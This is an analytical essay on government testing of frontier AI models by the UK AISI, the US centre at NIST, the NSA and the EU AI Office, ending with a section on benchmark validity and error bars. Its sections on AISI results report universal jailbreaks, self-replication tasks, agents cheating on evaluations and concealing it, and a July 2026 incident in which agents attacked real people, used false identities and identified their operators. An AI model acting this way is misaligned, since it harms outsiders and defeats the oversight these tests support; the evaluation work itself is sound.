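The access that advocates want has grown since 2021. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should test commercial products with only the access an ordinary customer could get, and explicitly did not want privileged access to companies' internal technology. Customer access is enough to compare products on the market, but not to find a dangerous ability before release or to examine a model that a company uses only internally. For those tasks, testers need the company's permission or a law that gives them access. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators can already conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. Private evaluators have no such powers of their own, and AI testing agencies have them only where a law provides them.

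Governments can also create standards for others to use. In 2018, the research project Gender Shades tested commercial facial recognition systems on people of different genders and skin types, building on a dataset and method that NIST had developed. IBM updated its system in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems itself and published about 1,200 pages of additional analysis. Buyers could compare products on the same test, which they could not do if each company chose its own.

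Public standards partly conflict with secret tests. An agency can publish its methods and overall results while keeping the questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good. Whittlestone and Clark favoured a mixed system in which governments set the aims and keep the core data, and universities and companies do some of the work. That seems sensible for most subjects. Governments have the strongest case for running tests themselves when the tests require classified knowledge or access that companies would otherwise refuse.

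### Risks that depend on use

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection to testing models in isolation is that a model's safety depends largely on how and where people use it. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message asking someone to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would have to refuse to write emails at all. The best defences are therefore outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

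The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The objection has limits. Some measures do make sense at the level of the model, as *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues in reply. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They don't expect a test to show that nobody can misuse a model, but they want third parties to lead testing for new attacks that the model makes possible, so that others can prepare.

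*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. If a model correctly explains how to grow a pathogen but the same instructions are easy to find online, its answers show that it has the knowledge, but not necessarily that it adds to the danger. Testers would therefore have to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and consider whether they could also get the materials and equipment.

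The objection therefore applies more to laboratory tests of frontier models than to the programme that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. They wanted governments to track which industries adopt AI, record cases of harm, and check systems after release. Unexpected capabilities have since drawn attention to the models, but answering many questions about harm requires information about their users.

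### What companies gain from tests

AI companies have been among the most prominent advocates of government testing, which makes some critics suspicious. Clark co-wrote the 2021 proposal, gave the UN speech and asked Congress in 2025 to fund more testing at CAISI, all while working for Anthropic. The company gets expert advice from such tests and can tell customers that the government has examined its models. If tests became compulsory, large companies could afford them more easily than small ones. An opinion article by AlgoSoc (2023) said the Bletchley summit looked increasingly like "safety washing", meaning it made companies and governments appear more responsible than they were.

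A company's interest in a policy doesn't show that the policy is bad. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of many of the industry's claims, also want outsiders to test models. Clark himself warned the Security Council about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant for them. Still, the suspicion is a good reason to check the details of a testing scheme. A company has much less influence over the outcome if it does not choose the tests, pay the testers or decide which results they publish.

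### Testing without consequences

The calculation about dangerous models assumed that the government would block a model that failed. Even an accurate test prevents no harm if nobody acts on the result. Under its agreement with NIST, Anthropic kept full control over whether and when to release its models. A voluntary test can still be useful, because the company may fix a problem or the government may warn hospitals and banks. But it can also let a government appear to be dealing with a risk while the company still decides whether to release the model.

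Tests may even do harm if people mistake a pass for proof of safety. In the example with a 10% chance of danger, about one in 46 of the models that passed would still be dangerous. Officials who relaxed other safeguards because of the pass could be worse off than if they had never tested. The UK's testing institute tried to avoid this by saying that it would not designate any AI system as "safe".

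Whittlestone and Clark warned that governments might set up a measurement body with little connection to the officials who make decisions. They recommended starting with small projects that answer a question a particular policy team has already asked. Several AI companies go further and state in their safety policies what they will do if a model reaches a given level of ability, such as tightening security or delaying its release. Governments could likewise decide how to respond before they run a test, when they don't yet know whose model will fail it.

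## Government testing programmes and what they have found

British officials have tested frontier models since November 2023, and American officials joined them the following year. Both depend mostly on developers' cooperation, while the European Union has written its powers into law.

| Body | Main subjects | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on users | Agreements with developers |
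| US testing centre within NIST (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models | Agreements with five developers |
| US National Security Agency, under Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks (classified tests) | Voluntary offers from developers |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, especially the most powerful | Legal power to demand it |

### The UK's AI Security Institute

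Britain's AISI has the longest public record. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic and OpenAI give AISI access voluntarily, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For some tests, AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it may measure capabilities that the public can't get a model to show.

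AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of work on more than 30 models. The institute usually gave each model every task ten times. It published trends rather than company rankings, so readers cannot match most results to a particular model.

AISI grades its cyberattack tasks by how much experience a person would need. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed 50% on average. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience. Models improved similarly on ordinary software tasks. In late 2023, they almost never completed tasks that would take an expert an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time.

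In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with people who have a PhD or similar experience. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher in relative terms, which works out to about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%.

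To test whether beginners could use a model's answers, AISI asked people without expertise to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be one to four, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%. AISI's margin of error, from 2.8 to 7.9 times, would put that rate between 41% and 66%.

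Writing a plan is still easier than carrying it out. AISI reports that beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence that the model helped, because the most motivated participants may have both used it more and worked harder. The models could look up the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but had trouble putting the pieces in the right order.

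Some of AISI's tests address the risk of losing control of a model. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Models did worst at the later stages, which include copying themselves to a new computer and staying there. AISI did not see any model try to replicate itself without being told to.

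AISI also tests developers' safeguards by looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. It has found one for every system it has tested. For one model, this took an expert ten minutes, using a flaw that was already public. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. Both attacks targeted safeguards against biological misuse, an area that companies protect unusually well. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness.

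### Simulated attack networks

Real attackers have to combine many skills, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over by itself. At the time of the Trends Report, models did poorly on them. One range had nine stages, and models rarely completed the second or third even when AISI tested each stage separately.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

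Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on "The Last Ones". If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions of the same release. Test results for one version may therefore not hold for a later one.

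AISI next spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate route to success. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

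On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's other attempt short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 to run, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429.

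Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the result's limits, drawing on AISI's technical report. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off one important protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. So AISI has shown that these models can take over a fairly well defended network from a favourable starting point when nobody is trying to stop them. In the next version of the range, AISI will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

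The jump from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt may partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, which would hide any partial progress by GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement in one generation, but it would have surprised a forecaster who knew the 27% figure less than "Zero Energy" surprised AISI.

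### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had a more serious surprise while comparing two ranges in July 2026. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. They discovered that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

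The agents did not escape from their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

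Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The 21% figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents understood that the people were real.

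AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun on July 25. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, criticised this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI had also had some warning in April, when it reported that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. It later admitted that it had not revisited its decision to allow internet access quickly enough as models improved.

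Outside experts disagreed about what the incident meant. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the agents had been asked to hack and had done so, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, found it worrying that agents from several developers choose methods their operators have not authorised, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this. Both can be right, because AISI's choices made the actions possible, but it had not asked for them or expected them to be so severe.

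AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each test, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI ran the "Zero Energy" tests without internet access, which is safer but removes resources that a real attacker would have.

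AISI also used simulations to measure how often models repeat the behaviour seen in the accident. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The American testing centre

The US centre has remained part of the standards agency NIST under three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

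CAISI first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

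The public has seen few of the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require any public account of the tests. CAISI published more about Chinese models that anyone can download, because it needs no agreement to test them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what such a test can add. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had released the model in June and described its programming ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI ran it on its own servers and first reproduced two of the developer's published scores, to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then compared the model with American ones:

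| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored close to the American models on science questions but far below them on the private programming test, where it also scored well below the older Claude Opus 4.6. One possible reason is that models can learn from public test questions during training. Another is that the private test was harder, which made differences between models easier to see. Either way, the developer's description overstated the model's programming ability.

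CAISI also tested areas where Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a known flaw. Its refusals matter less than those of a closed model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

On July 23, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

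The centre's position has weakened in other ways. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. ABC's report gives no example of a finding being changed.

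The centre's mandate combines testing with promotion, as the 2025 Action Plan does. NIST's official web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include testing American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

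Some results still come out through partners. In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a research agreement with the centre. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), government experts advised on the subjects to cover. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful. Earlier tests had mostly used obviously harmful requests.

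Scale AI tested about 30 models on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were typically right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models answered most questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when they judged the risk to be high and the benefit low. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but it does not show how much a beginner could achieve with the answers. AISI's comparison of people with and without a model is better evidence of that.

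### The classified benchmark

President Trump gave the main decision about dangerous cyber abilities to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026, requires several departments to develop a classified way of testing models' cyberattack skills. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

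A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The government helps choose those partners. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval for new models.

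Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. AISI's attempts on the "Zero Energy" range typically took one or two days each, and testers can run several at once. But AISI needed five months to build the range, so officials could not build a comparable test for an unfamiliar ability in thirty days. The model may also improve before its public release, as Mythos Preview did between versions.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers may decline to take part, or that the NSA may define the covered models too narrowly. The order provides no new money. Officials had until August 1 to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but the order leaves many details open, including the definition of a covered model.

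In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The paper proposed that research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish the criteria for trusted partners. Outside checks would take more time, but they would let the government keep the test questions secret without expecting everyone to trust unchecked results.

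### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU has gone furthest in giving officials legal power over developers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

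The Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

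The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026, so the Office has not had time to build a testing record like AISI's. Companies that sell models in Europe cannot lawfully refuse a valid request from the Office, whereas they could stop cooperating with AISI and CAISI after an unwelcome result.

AISI, the American centre and the EU also belong to a ten-member international network, along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. AISI reports that members ran a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice.

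The network's main use is to make results comparable, since scores depend on the prompts and token limits each government chooses. Smaller members can also learn from the larger programmes. The network cannot compel a developer to do anything.

### Whether results changed decisions

Testing has most clearly affected official advice in the UK. When AISI published its "Zero Energy" results, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix security flaws within hours rather than days. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks by themselves.

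The NCSC also used AISI's measurements to judge how long organisations had to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh used a slightly shorter estimate of 4 to 6 months and concluded that downloadable models would probably match the Astra models during 2027. The NCSC acknowledged that most of its advice was familiar, so the tests mainly changed how urgent it was.

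The most drastic US decision of 2026 is harder to connect to a government test. Tech Times (2026) reported that on June 12 the government used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "from global access" because of their cyber abilities. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order based on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and contrasts this with the voluntary approach.

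Neither account names the test that persuaded officials. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic and may have measured these abilities itself, but officials could also have relied on the company's own results. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government will act on a model's cyber abilities, but weak evidence that government measurement prompted the action.

Measurement helps in judging whether the ban made sense. Tech Times argued that the ban failed almost at once, because GLM-5.2 came out the next day and had matched or approached leading American models on the relevant skills in two private evaluations. CAISI's results were less favourable to the Chinese model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. On those results, restricting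 the strongest models could still have given defenders some extra months. However, CAISI did not report scores for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the exact gap between them and GLM-5.2 can't be calculated from its figures. The ban also didn't keep the models from every foreign user for long, since AISI was testing Mythos 5 in Britain by late July.

Late in September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors who would check whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. If the auditors do most of the checking, the government will depend on evidence it did not collect.

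### Whether the tests found anything developers had missed

The strongest case is AISI's work on safeguards. Companies have good reason to fix any universal jailbreak they know of before releasing a model, yet AISI found one in every system it tested, and at least one of these attacks was new. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method that could produce such attacks against the best-defended systems. Developers can use these results to fix their products, but AISI's figures don't separate improvements prompted by its tests from those companies were already making.

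The tests have also revealed unwanted behaviour. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. The incident later that month went further than AISI had expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported incidents with their own agents, so the developers knew that agents could act outside their instructions. AISI added evidence, obtained partly by accident, of how far an agent might go.

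The public record contains no clear case of a government tester finding a dangerous capability that the developer had overlooked. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software in the same month that AISI published its own results. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its tests of Astra could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The following month, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level, as OODA Loop reported. AISI did not publish its "Zero Energy" results until December.

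AISI's result still provided independent confirmation on a network that OpenAI had not designed, which matters to people who do not want to rely on a company's account of its own product. But confirming an ability is different from finding one that nobody had noticed, which is what people who cite unexpected capabilities as a reason for government testing say it will do.

The public record could easily be missing such cases. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but published only a few, and the NSA's results are classified. AISI does not identify most of the models in its Trends Report. A tester who warns a developer privately before release may prevent a problem that the public never hears about. If the unpublished evaluations gave developers no new information, the public would not know that either.

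AISI recorded its prediction about "Zero Energy" before the test, so everyone could see that the models had surprised the institute. If developers also recorded their predictions, outsiders could count how often official testers found something the developer had not foreseen.

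## How far a test result can be trusted

AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in all 12 of its attempts, but readers still had to decide what that implied about real networks. Measurement scientists apply the same few standards to any test, whether of steel, blood or drinking water. Testers should define what they want to measure and show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what they defined. They should get about the same result when they repeat the test, and they should state how uncertain the result is. Another laboratory should be able to get a comparable result.

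AI testers cannot check a reasoning benchmark the way a laboratory checks its scales with a one-kilogram weight, because no model has a known amount of reasoning ability.

### Defining the quantity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the experts considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Benchmarks for qualities such as "harmlessness" often lacked one.

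Many things researchers want to measure also combine several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a model must also understand the question and do the arithmetic to get an answer right. If it gets one wrong, the score doesn't show which of these abilities failed. Bean and colleagues recommend testing each one separately. Government testers give the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July.

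The percentages in the review are approximate. Two experts independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside conferences.

A government has to be just as specific about what it wants to know. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. Testers can answer a much narrower question, such as whether the model can take over a particular kind of network without human help, using at most 100 million tokens.

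### Whether the test measures it

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 41% used at least some artificial ones. About 27% used questions that were simply easy to obtain, which can bias a result in ways that are hard to notice. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. Only about half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

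Two models with similar scores on a broad index can perform differently on a particular kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

The gap is itself uncertain. An earlier round of the test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had as many, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about 2 to 32 points. Fable 5.2 would probably still be better at this kind of work, but the size of its lead would be unclear.

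*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch's own tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as the staff do.

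A single index can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the separate scores.

Psychologists check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. Scores on a reasoning test should agree closely with scores on other reasoning tests, and less closely with scores on a vocabulary test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. Checking for the weaker agreement is difficult with AI models, because a model that does better on one test tends to do better on nearly all of them. Ruan and colleagues found that one number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the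 variation in standard benchmark scores. Two benchmarks can therefore agree closely even if they test quite different skills.

### Repeating a test

A model may answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks its next token partly at random. Testers can turn this randomness off, but the international network warns that answers may still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests from different users.

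UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents handle everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts. Researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks.

How much a model's inconsistency matters depends on how the model is used. If a model has an 80% chance of success at a task and each attempt is independent, it will succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time, which matters to a company that wants an agent to pay its bills. But it will succeed at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, which matters to a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying. Testers should therefore say which of these rates they are reporting.

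### Comparing results between laboratories

Laboratories can test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, because results also depend on the software that gives the model tools and access to files. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another, so their ranking depends partly on the environment. One of Meta's models scored 56% in the first environment and 38.1% in the second.

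The network distinguishes between grading answers and producing them. Testers who want to compare models should grade all the answers in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on their purpose. The same prompt may suit one model badly, so testers who want to know the most that each model can do should adapt the prompt to each one. The token limit should also depend on the testers' purpose, since raising it can change scores a great deal.

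The model itself may also differ slightly between providers, because some store its weights less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text it can process at once. The network recommends running a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores before testing GLM-5.2 further.

### The uncertainty of a score

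Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The basic calculation is simple. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error and the 95% interval are

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

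interval = s ± 1.96 · SE

If a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%. If researchers drew many new samples of 100 questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average. They would need 400 questions to halve the interval's width.

The formula fails when a model never succeeds. If s is 0, the standard error is also 0, which would mean that the tester was completely certain. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making a run of failures very unlikely. With a success rate of p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so a model that fails 60 times could still have a true success rate of about 5%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries:

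| Tries without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A government cannot rule out a rare but serious failure with a small test, which matters more if millions of people will use the model. Estimates from a test also hold only if the tries resemble real use. If a model fails a task sixty times with a poor prompt, testers still know little about how it would do with a better one.

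#### Related questions

The basic formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE² (grouped) = SE² (basic) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the sum is positive and the uncertainty grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

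#### Comparing two models

Related answers can also make a comparison more precise. If two models take the same test, they will usually find many of the same questions hard. Miller therefore recommends comparing their answers question by question:

SE² (difference) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 · r · SE(A) · SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. Suppose that the models get 50% and 56% on the same 400 questions. If a tester treats the two results as unrelated, the interval for the difference is about −1 to 13 points, so the models might be equally good. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval is 1 to 11, and the second model is probably better.

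Testers can also reduce uncertainty by asking each question several times, but only up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Asking each one ten times reduces it by 60%, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so the tester needs more questions to reduce it further.

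#### NIST's and AISI's statistical models

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all similar questions, and estimates of it are more uncertain because the test includes only a sample of them. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A government usually needs to know generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the questions in its test.

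NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which statisticians already use in other fields. Like Truong and colleagues' method for scaling laws, these models can estimate each AI model's ability separately from each question's difficulty, and they treat the difficulties as a sample from a wider range. NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. They often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they depend on more assumptions about the data.

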